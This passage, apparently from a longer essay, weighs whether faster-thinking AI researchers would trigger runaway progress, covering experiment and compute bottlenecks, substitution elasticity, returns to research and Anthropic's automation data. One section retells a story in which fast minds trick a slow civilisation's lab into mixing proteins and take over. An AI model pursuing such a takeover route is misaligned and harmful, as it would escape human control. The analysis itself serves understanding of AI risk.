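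In Yudkowsky's halving series, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before, so all of them fit into four years. Now suppose that after each round of research, somebody needs a year to build the new computers. After *n* doublings, the time elapsed in years is

$$4\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^n}\right) + n$$

The first part never exceeds four years, but the second keeps growing.

| Doublings | Years elapsed without a delay | Years elapsed with a one-year delay |
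|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 4 | 24 |

The runaway disappears because even infinitely fast researchers could only triple the rate of progress. People of ordinary speed would need three years for each doubling of computer speed, two for research and one for building, and the year of building would remain. The change would still be big. Computers would double in speed about six times in the first ten years, making them 64 times faster instead of 8 times, and about once a year after that.

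How realistic a year is depends on whether existing factories can make the new chips. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make in an existing factory, but a new factory takes years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. With a delay of three months instead of a year, the series gives 24 doublings in ten years, which would make computers more than ten million times faster if physics allowed it. A fixed delay therefore rules out infinite speed in finite time, but a short one still allows very rapid growth.

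The delay might also shrink. Hutter imagines emulated people sending out designs for better computers and for better machines to build them, with ordinary people playing a shrinking part. If each generation of machines cut the building time by a tenth, the delays would add up to ten years, and the runaway would return after fourteen years. But if building always took at least some minimum time, even a day, the runaway would disappear again.

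### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly attacks a scenario in which an AI takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold. It then emails laboratories to order custom proteins, and two days later it has a device that can build more advanced machines. Kelly thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He uses "thinkism" to mean the mistaken belief that thinking well enough about a problem can solve it without experiments.

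For example, he argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the published research and thinking about it, because scientists haven't collected the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but someone would have to check the simulation against real cells, and those checks could go no faster than the cells themselves.

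Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science and ask questions no person would think of, but he denies that the discoveries would come within hours or days. The argument from speed is weaker for his main examples, ageing and nuclear fusion, than for a program that rewrites itself. A reader of his essay replied that once scientists can model enough of the world, experimenting on the model is a form of thinking.

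The first step of the scenario has since come partly true. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It saved biologists an enormous amount of slow work, but only after DeepMind had trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over roughly fifty years.

Hutter points out that a sped-up agent gets fewer observations per hour of thought, which helps explain why more thinking can't always make up for less data. If an experiment produces one result a day, a mind running 200 times faster gets one every 200 subjective days. At a million-fold speed-up, it waits about 2,700 subjective years for each result.

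Johannes Kepler worked for about five years on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars before he found, in 1605, that its orbit is an ellipse. A Kepler running a thousand times faster could have done this in two days, but Brahe would still have needed about twenty years to make the observations. Hutter thinks there is a limit to how much information a slow agent can use, but he is less sure that there is a limit to what a fast agent can do with little information. He points out that the internet already gives people almost instant access to more information than they can process. This suggests that human researchers are often limited more by time to think than by data, so a fast mind could probably make many discoveries before it had to wait for new experiments.

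### A year for every day

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen considers a different kind of speed-up in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. The chamber comes from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*. Its door opens once a day, and a year passes inside before it opens again. Nothing can go in or out between openings. People inside live 365 times as fast as everyone else.

Gwern argues that the chamber would change little if it were real. Its users would age a year inside, so they would gain no extra life. They would live in something like a prison, with stored food and no doctor unless they brought one. A researcher whose hard drive failed, or who needed a single email answered, might have to wait until the door opened. The chamber would be worth using mainly where a head start is valuable, as it might be for programmers competing with another company or analysts at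 a hedge fund. Even then, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup, because programmers who came out after a day with a year's worth of improvements would still have to get them reviewed, test them in the outside world and deliver them to users.

An emulation running 365 times faster would have several advantages. It could communicate with the outside world, although a web page that loads in one second would take six subjective minutes. If it had to wait for something, it could switch to another task or slow itself down. Power stations and factories outside would support it, so it wouldn't need to bring its own supplies. It could also use outside resources, it wouldn't age, and it could change itself in ways that people can't.

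Switching tasks is probably the most useful of these. Suppose a mind running 200 times faster does experiments that take a week each, and needs a subjective week to plan and analyse each one. With enough laboratories, it could keep 200 experiments going at once. But if each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, fifty of them will still take about a year. The mind could slow itself down to make the year feel shorter, but the results wouldn't arrive any sooner.

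The chamber also has an advantage over an emulation, because it speeds up the physical things inside it. Gwern suggests using it to ripen cheese, or to find out in 10,000 days whether a disk would still be readable after 10,000 years. It could also speed up experiments on ageing in monkeys, which he thinks might be revolutionary. An emulation speeds up only its own thoughts and whatever it can simulate. Monkeys outside the simulation would still age at the usual rate, so the chamber would be more useful for the problems Kelly has in mind.

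### Laboratories that close at night

Yudkowsky calls the number of events that can happen one after another "serial causal depth", and adding people doesn't increase it. In his 2013 report, he notes that the chip company Intel had not tried to produce new chips twice as fast by doubling its research staff. He infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on other discoveries it had not yet made.

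In a mailing-list debate excerpted in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson had similarly observed that the world's population had tripled since 1930, but the time computers took to double in speed had not fallen to match. He also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers would halve that time. These examples suggest that extra people don't speed up chip development very much, but they don't show whether faster people would. Faster thinking would help a lot if researchers are mostly waiting for each other's ideas, but hardly at all if they are waiting for factories.

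What a fast mind would have to wait for depends on the field. Yudkowsky thinks that particle physicists mostly have to wait for accelerators, and some astronomers for space telescopes. Doubling the speed of every astronomer might just leave them waiting for telescope time. He writes that in pure mathematics, only the researchers' thinking speed limits progress.

He believes that most fields are closer to mathematics in this respect, because most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the bottleneck, they would keep it running overnight, as astronomers and particle physicists do. A laboratory that closes so its staff can sleep would work faster with researchers who never slept.

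This is good evidence that thinking is a bottleneck in most laboratories today, but not that they could work a thousand times faster. A laboratory that uses its equipment for eight hours a day could do three times as much work before the equipment was busy around the clock, and one that uses it for only an hour a day could do 24 times as much. After that, the laboratory would have to buy more equipment, which helps only with experiments that can run side by side. Some experiments, such as growing cells, also continue overnight with nobody there, so a dark laboratory may still be in use.

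Yudkowsky expects people to invest in faster equipment once slow equipment becomes the bottleneck. There has been little reason to build very fast robot hands while slow human brains control most laboratory work. But he concedes that building better equipment takes longer than rewriting a program, and he compares the delay to what happened in the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942.

A chain reaction grows if each generation of neutrons is larger than the last. In the Chicago reactor, each generation was 0.06 percent larger, but about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from fragments of atoms that had already split. The reaction would have died out without these late neutrons, so it could grow only as fast as they appeared. It doubled every two minutes, but would have doubled every tenth of a second if the neutrons released immediately had produced the same growth per generation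 on their own. Slow equipment might hold back a fast mind in the same way, even if it did only a small part of the work.

However, a wait that is long for a fast mind may be short for everyone else. Yudkowsky mentions laboratories that could deliver custom proteins in 72 hours. A mind running a million times faster than ours would wait about 8,000 subjective years for them, but only three days would pass for us. He therefore prefers to imagine a whole fast civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, rather than a spirit trapped in a statue. Its members would spend the wait planning how to get faster tools.

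He also argued that if computation alone could predict protein structures, machines built atom by atom would probably follow very soon. Six years after AlphaFold 2, they have not. AlphaFold is a specialised program, so this doesn't test what a fast general mind would do with the same ability. But it suggests that solving a hard problem on a computer may not lead quickly to new physical tools.

### Three frames of a falling apple

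Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is about how much a fast mind could learn from the data it already has. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 by our standards. One day the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After about a month and a half, people have received some four million bits, which turn out to be one frame of something like a film. The next frame arrives ten years later.

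By then physicists have two leading theories of what the first frame shows, and the second frame rules one of them out. They gradually work out the physics of another universe, where beings who think far more slowly are running ours as a simulation. The people eventually get access to the aliens' internet, read their physics papers and trick someone into mixing proteins from a laboratory. The proteins assemble into tiny machines, and the people take over. From the first signal to the takeover, three days pass for the aliens and half a billion years for the people.

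Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. In theory, each new bit can rule out, on average, up to half of the remaining possibilities. He claims that an ideal superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the webcam would not record the necessary information. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two falling apples on a video move downwards together, not towards each other. The pull between two apples half a metre apart would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish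 needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

More frames wouldn't solve the problem, because the 2,000th frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 1,999. Many other explanations would also fit the footage, such as a camera on an accelerating spaceship or a ground that attracts things. titotal illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were generated by computer programs that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

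This is a convincing argument that nobody could confirm general relativity from the video, but a weaker one against Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence would have thought of the theory. The spaceship even supports his claim, because Einstein started from the similar idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Thought can produce hypotheses, but choosing between them still requires the right data.

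Neither side's example closely matches the argument from speed. The people in the story are cleverer than we are as well as faster, there is a whole planet of them, and they succeed by using the aliens' experiments and laboratories. The mind watching the apple is already a superintelligence. A sped-up person would learn less from the same data, but would start with all of recorded science instead of three frames of video.

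### Nobody complains that nature is slow

In 2011 Sandberg listed several things that might limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself, including money, experiments, complex software, hardware and the speed of light. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argue that none of these would be a serious obstacle. They count an increase in intelligence to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level as an explosion, even if it takes a century.

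Loosemore and Goertzel accept that slow experiments could delay an AI that needed a laboratory to develop faster hardware, but they think a clever experimenter may find a quicker route. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, for example, an AI might get the same information from a series of tiny experiments. They note that companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limit on experimental speed just as it ran short of scientists, so extra scientists would surely find some faster methods.

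That is a good reason to think experiments could go faster than they do now, but it doesn't show how much faster. If waiting takes up a tenth of a project today, researchers will rightly complain about the shortage of thinkers. Yet faster thinking could speed up the project at most tenfold, well short of the essay's target, and no coincidence would be involved. Loosemore and Goertzel also write that a mind at 1,000 times the human level might produce a thousand years of science in one year, but they assume that physical experiments don't slow it down.

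They deal with most of the other obstacles more easily. Governments would find the money, as the United States did for the Apollo programme. Signals in the brain are so slow that electronic ones could be a thousand times faster before the speed of light became a problem. If the software were too complex to improve, the AI could leave it alone and build faster hardware. But building hardware in factories is the part of the work that involves the most waiting. An AI that could improve its software would avoid that wait, at least at first.

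### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

By 2026, AI was fast and capable enough for people to compare fields that require little waiting with fields that require a lot. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), the computer scientist Nathan DeBardeleben asks what would limit science if AI did all computer-based research better, faster and more cheaply than people. He expects experiments, reliable evidence and human decisions to become the main limits. Mathematics is an exception, because a computer can both search for a proof and check it.

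AI has made great progress there. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems, found with about $2,000 worth of tokens. In October, OpenAI released 372 groups of results after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben reports that each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

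The following month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. They needed about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that computers can check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians had verified it with several programs by the next day.

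Even in mathematics, people may have to wait to understand a result. Alpöge doesn't yet follow all of the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for it, will wait at least two years before considering whether to award the prize. But an AI could use the theorem at once.

In medicine, AI has shortened the early stages of drug development most. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes a lung drug for which AI chose the target and designed the molecule. Researchers went from the target to a candidate ready for further testing in 18 months, instead of the three to four years traditional methods would have needed. Alex Zhavoronkov, the founder of Insilico Medicine, said in July 2026 that getting a drug from discovery to development normally takes about four and a half years. He estimated that working in China saves about two of those years, and that adding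 AI brings the total down to nine to twelve months (City News Service, *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?*, 2026). By his figures, AI itself makes this stage about three times faster.

After that, the drug has to go through trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives several months for the first phase, up to two years for the second and one to four years for the third. If the trials take five years in total, cutting the earlier work from four and a half years to one would make the whole process 1.6 times faster, and eliminating it would make the process 1.9 times faster. As of October 2026, American regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

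Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that better drugs could shorten trials to about a year. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies that this confuses how likely a trial is to succeed with how long it takes. Researchers still have to recruit patients, and patients' bodies need time to process a drug and develop side effects. However, a higher success rate would mean fewer failed trials before a working drug is found. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that companies built around AI get 45 percent of their drugs through the second phase of trials, against 29 percent for the whole industry, although the data are limited.

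Automated laboratories could shorten some waits in biology. DeBardeleben describes systems in which AI agents propose an experiment, run the instruments, analyse the result and choose what to measure next. These systems work best with standard samples and equipment. They save time between experiments, but cells still take just as long to divide.

AI agents at Amazon took a week to do some chip design work that had taken engineers months, but the factory still needs about three months to make a chip. The next table compares such waits for a mind running 200 times faster than a person and for one running a million times faster. The lower speed is near the top of what the evidence from 2026 supports.

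| Wait | Outside time | Subjective time at 200× | Subjective time at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page loads | 1 second | 3 minutes | 12 days |
| Human cell in a dish divides | about 1 day | 7 months | 2,700 years |
| Factory makes an advanced chip | about 3 months | 50 years | 250,000 years |
| Third phase of a drug trial | 1 to 4 years | 200 to 800 years | 1 to 4 million years |
| TSMC builds its first Arizona factory | about 3.5 years | 700 years | 3.5 million years |

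### How much of this is speed?

The contrast between mathematics and medicine fits the idea that waiting is a major bottleneck, but the two fields also differ in other ways. A computer can check a proof with certainty, and extra thinking helps AI most where it can check its work. Developers can also use such checks to train models, so models may simply be better at mathematics than at biology.

The mathematical results also don't show what speed alone can do. If Claude thinks 200 times faster than a person, one copy working for six weeks does about 23 years of thinking. Mathematicians had spent far longer than that on the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude must have had some other advantage, such as greater ability, broader knowledge or many copies working at once. The average result in OpenAI's October release took three hours, which at the same speed-up would be 600 hours of thinking, or about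 fifteen working weeks. Most experts couldn't settle a long-standing open problem in that time. But the model succeeded on only about a tenth of the problems, and if it spent as long on each failure, it did more than a thousand years of one person's work in total. Mathematicians might have solved some of these problems too if they had spent that long on them.

As a step towards the Riemann proof, an OpenAI model proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this proof uses many ideas people had already tried, but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. That suggests some of the AI's advantage came from persistence or breadth. An ordinary mind with much more time might have combined the same ideas. But the proof of the full hypothesis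 looked completely different to Keating at first glance.

A model that redesigned only its own software would not have to wait for drug trials or chip factories, but unlike a mathematician proving theorems, it would still have to wait for experiments. To test a new way of training models, it would have to train one, and its own speed would not make the computers doing the training run any faster.

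## Would faster AI researchers set off runaway progress in AI?

If an AI company's researchers thought fifty times faster, they would have far more ideas to test on the same chips. Experts disagree about how much faster the company's AI would then improve, and about whether each improvement would speed up the next enough to cause runaway progress.

### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies. Each has total computing power equal to ten million H100s (a widely used AI chip) running for a year.

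| Company | Researchers | Their ability | Time to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | Median for a leading AI company | 1 week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | The usual mixture | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | Equal to the best people | 1 year at 50× speed, or 50 subjective years |

SlowCorp gets fifty times as many chips during its week, so it can do as much computation as NormalCorp does in a year. But its staff have only a week to think of experiments, write the code and make sense of the results. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's algorithmic progress, which means better methods that get more out of the same computing power.

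Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is much like going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, because in both cases the researchers get 50 times as much time and more and better colleagues. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do badly should therefore expect AutomatedCorp to do very well. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is that AutomatedCorp's algorithms would improve about 20 times faster than NormalCorp's. A reader who still expects AutomatedCorp to gain little should also expect SlowCorp to lose little.

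They concede that the two steps differ in several ways. Extra workers help less as a company grows, which is why SlowCorp has only a fifth of NormalCorp's staff while AutomatedCorp has fifty times as many. People also need a while to get started, so going from a week to a year may help more than going from a year to fifty years. And if a company depends on a few brilliant people, losing them may hurt SlowCorp more than having more of them helps AutomatedCorp.

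The most serious difference is that NormalCorp presumably divides its budget sensibly between researchers and chips, while AutomatedCorp might have far more research effort than its chips can support. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but a farm with a hundred times as much water doesn't grow much more, because it runs short of land. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much. The computing power behind AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and researchers have kept making progress throughout, so progress probably doesn't depend on today's particular balance between researchers and chips.

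They also imagine aliens who have our chips but think fifty times more slowly than we do. To these aliens, an ordinary human company would look like AutomatedCorp. The aliens might argue that faster researchers would soon run out of useful things to do, and they would be wrong. We have no general reason to think that extra thought stops helping at exactly human speed. This is a fair reply to anyone who merely assumes a limit, but specific evidence that a lack of chips already holds researchers back would count against it.

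### How much of the gain comes from speed?

The 20-fold figure doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because AutomatedCorp's researchers are also more numerous and more able. A few people have guessed at the effect of speed separately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that AI as a whole would progress twice as fast if researchers worked about five times faster. It puts the equivalent figure in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at around eight times. Anthropic's estimate implies that researchers would have to be about forty times as productive as they would be without AI to double the pace of progress.

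We can compare these guesses with Yudkowsky's 50-fold gain from a thousand-fold speed-up if we assume that each doubling of researchers' speed multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor.

| Source of the guess | Researchers' speed-up | Effect on progress | Implied effect of a 50-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40× | 2× | 2× |
| AI Futures Project | about 8× | 2× | 4× |
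| Redwood Research | about 5× | 2× | 5× |
| Yudkowsky | 1,000× | 50× | 9× |

None of these figures comes from an experiment, and they don't all measure quite the same thing. But they all imply that most of a 50-fold speed-up would be wasted.

A real automated laboratory would probably get most of its extra labour from running many AI researchers rather than from the speed of each one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million. The company has enough chips to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, and an AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person a working day. They allow for the estimate being ten times too high or too low, and they assume that an expert AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Even two million would be hundreds of times as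 many researchers as any AI company employs, whereas each copy might think only tens of times faster than a person.

Ability could matter more than speed or numbers. Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. Similarly, Finney thought that no amount of time would lead an average person to general relativity.

### Forty chips each

NormalCorp has 2,500 chips per researcher. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its computing power to run its researchers, which leaves 40 chips per researcher for experiments. Since these researchers think fifty times faster, they have about 1/3,000 as much computing power for experiments per hour of thought as NormalCorp's researchers.

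By that time, better methods would have reduced the computing power that experiments need. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that AutomatedCorp could train a model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, in 15,000 chip-hours. A researcher using only their own 40 chips would wait 16 days for the result, or about two subjective years. The researchers would instead pool their chips and run a few carefully chosen experiments.

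This shortage is the main objection to the idea that faster researchers would transform AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other training. According to Chan and colleagues, the final runs can also take three months or more, although a company can keep improving a model afterwards without training it again from scratch.

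How much the shortage of computing power matters depends on whether thought can replace experiments. Suppose a team wants to find the best of 100 training methods, and testing each one takes a day on all of its chips. Testing them all would take 100 days. With more time to think, the team might use theory and past results to rule out 90 of the methods, then test the other ten in ten days with a tenth of the computing power. But if nobody can tell how well a method works without trying it, the team still has to test all 100, however much time it has to think.

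Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If *K* is computing power and *L* is the amount of thinking, and the two start out equally important, a standard formula for total research effort is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When σ is above 1, thought and computing power are substitutes, and a company with enough of one needs little of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarcer limits output. The next table shows what happens if *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows.

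| σ | Research effort with 100× the thinking | With 1,000,000× the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | just under 2× | 2× |
| 1 | 10× | 1,000× |
| 2.58 | 35× | about 320,000× |

A million-fold increase in thinking could therefore do almost nothing or almost everything, depending on a number that researchers have barely begun to measure.

### Two answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 data points each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. If the companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their costs, they were substituting computing power for people. Using this method, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58,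 which would let faster researchers get around a shortage of chips.

They then changed one assumption. Leading models keep getting bigger, and research on a bigger model may need bigger experiments, so they counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model each company could afford, instead of its raw computing power. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies were spending a growing share of their money on them, which suggests the companies had no alternative. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

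The two results have opposite implications. If σ is above 1, AI researchers could set off an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips, provided they improve faster than ideas become harder to find. If σ is below 1, the stock of chips caps research effort. Progress could then run away only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers would eventually cause an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

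Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second estimate, because a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments never changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. The difference would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same for ten years, but nobody knows whether it did.

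Even if large experiments are essential, researchers might get more out of small ones. If they could reliably learn what works at full size from tests a thousandth as large, the same chips could run a thousand times as many tests. Developers already use small models to predict how well larger ones will perform. A mind that kept getting better at such predictions would be replacing computing power with thought, which the second estimate doesn't allow for.

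### Thirty copies, thirty times faster

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that the research group held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The group asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies had replaced each employee at their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times faster, while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers estimated that this 900-fold increase in labour would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times faster.

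Most interviewees thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said experiments already had to wait for chips, so extra researchers would not make an enormous difference. Small experiments would speed up most, because most of the time they take is spent writing code. However, some methods work only on large models. One interviewee said training on human feedback might not improve GPT-2, a small model from 2019, although it works on GPT-3.

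Others saw more room for improvement. Researchers sometimes run an experiment, look at the results and realise they were asking the wrong question. One interviewee expected a significant gain if every experiment were free of such mistakes. Another suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that the copies might be better at picking them.

If the copies' speed and their number contributed equally, thinking 30 times faster would by itself make progress 1.4 to 4.5 times faster. Speed should contribute somewhat more than number, since it also helps with work that has to be done in sequence. But these are guesses by five people from Forethought's own network, made before AI agents could do much research.

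### When each improvement speeds up the next

These estimates describe a single jump in the pace of research. An intelligence explosion also needs compounding, in which better AI does more research and so produces still better AI.

The simplest model has two parts. Let *R* be all the research anyone has done so far and *A* the capability of the AI it has produced. Capability grows as a power of accumulated research, and since AI systems now do the research, the amount they do each year is proportional to their capability:

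$$A = R^{\,r} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = A$$

The exponent *r* measures the returns to research. Doubling *A* requires multiplying *R* by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, but once *A* has doubled, research goes twice as fast. Each doubling of capability therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year | All further doublings |
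|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 1,023 years | never end |
| 0.8 | 1.19× | 25 years | never end |
| 1 | 1× | 10 years | never end |
| 1.2 | 0.89× | 6.3 years | within 9.2 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72× | 3.4 years | within 3.6 years |

When *r* is above 1, growth accelerates and would become infinite at a finite date, as in Solomonoff's equations. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and when *r* is below 1, growth slows down. Yudkowsky's halving series, in which every doubling needs the same amount of research, corresponds to an infinite *r*.

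Making the researchers a thousand times faster divides every duration in the table by a thousand but leaves *r* unchanged, so speed can't turn a process that slows down into one that runs away. That may not matter much in practice. With *r* at 0.8 and enough chips, a thousand-fold speed-up would shorten ten doublings from 25 years to nine days. The mind would then be a thousand times more capable by this measure, without runaway growth.

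### What is the value of *r*?

Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the growth of three subfields of AI research with the progress in each. Their central estimates of *r* were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent ranges were roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out what might happen if AI took over all AI research. They start with a recent estimate that every 4.5 months, better software halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. With AI doing the research, each doubling of efficiency would take about 76 percent as long as the last. After nine doublings, or 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

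The calculation uses an average in which doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. That seems odd, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on this assumption. If doubling the researchers only doubled the rate, with the same *r*, progress would become ten times faster in about 23 months.

The effect of computing power is a bigger worry. Researchers' supply of it grew rapidly throughout the period, and some new methods, including the design that underlies modern language models, are much more useful at large scale. Chan and colleagues accept that with a fixed stock of chips, *r* would be lower than the historical data suggest. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*.

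Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler method to estimate *r* at about 1. The efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so have the numbers of researchers and chips working on them. Some researchers think efficiency has grown tenfold a year, which would put *r* at about 2. But all of these figures count chips as part of the research effort, so they overstate what extra thinking could do by itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns may be high enough for runaway growth in software, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

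### Harder and harder to find

Walsh argued in 2016 that self-improvement would run into diminishing returns, as many technologies do once people have made the easy improvements. If each generation of AI improved by only half as much as the one before, it could improve forever without becoming twice as intelligent as it was at the start.

Chalmers answered a similar objection in 2010. He expected a small gain in intelligence to produce a larger gain in the next generation, because small differences in ability can greatly affect what someone designs. His example was Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. The example shows that ability matters a great deal at the human level, but not that returns to ability remain high beyond that level.

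The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more detailed case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress in other fields, including farming and medicine, has also required more and more effort. Thorstad concludes that an AI trying to improve itself would likewise find good ideas getting scarcer.

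This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't imply that *r* is below 1 for chips. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so *r* was about 5 by the measure above. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the amount of research, chip progress would have run away long ago. That didn't happen because the researchers were people, and better chips didn't produce more of them.

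Thorstad's other main argument is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady improvement. Extra thinking time gives similar results, since each doubling adds a roughly fixed number of points, or fewer. But the amount of research an AI company can do also depends on how many copies of its models it can run. If a new method halves the cost of running a model, the company can run twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues' assumption that research effort keeps pace with progress is easiest to defend in this case, though the resulting growth is in the number of minds rather than their quality.

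*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency from capability in a model of AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency supplies more AI labour for the tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share that only people can do. Because the tasks are complements, extra AI labour becomes less useful if the human tasks remain. The argument from speed avoids this problem by assuming a mind that can do all of a researcher's work, but the problem does apply to AI systems in 2026.

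### The record at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how AI contributes to its own development. In 2026 it also let METR, the group behind RE-Bench, examine its internal data for eleven weeks and interview about fifteen of its staff.

| Measure | Result | How anyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of approved code | From a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic's own count |
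| Research and development led by Claude under human supervision | From about 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic's estimate, using ratings by its own models |
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by spring 2026 | Anthropic's own count |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times what it would be without AI | Informal polls and interviews |
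| Rate at which the models improve | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR's analysis of benchmark scores |

The amount of code is the easiest of these to count, but it is a poor measure of how fast research is going. In a July note, METR (2026) points out that the eightfold increase fits two very different situations. AI may have sped up coding by a factor of 23 or more, and researchers spent much of the time they saved on other work. Or it may have sped up coding far less, and researchers chose to write more code because more code was useful. In the first case, the other parts of the job become the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law.

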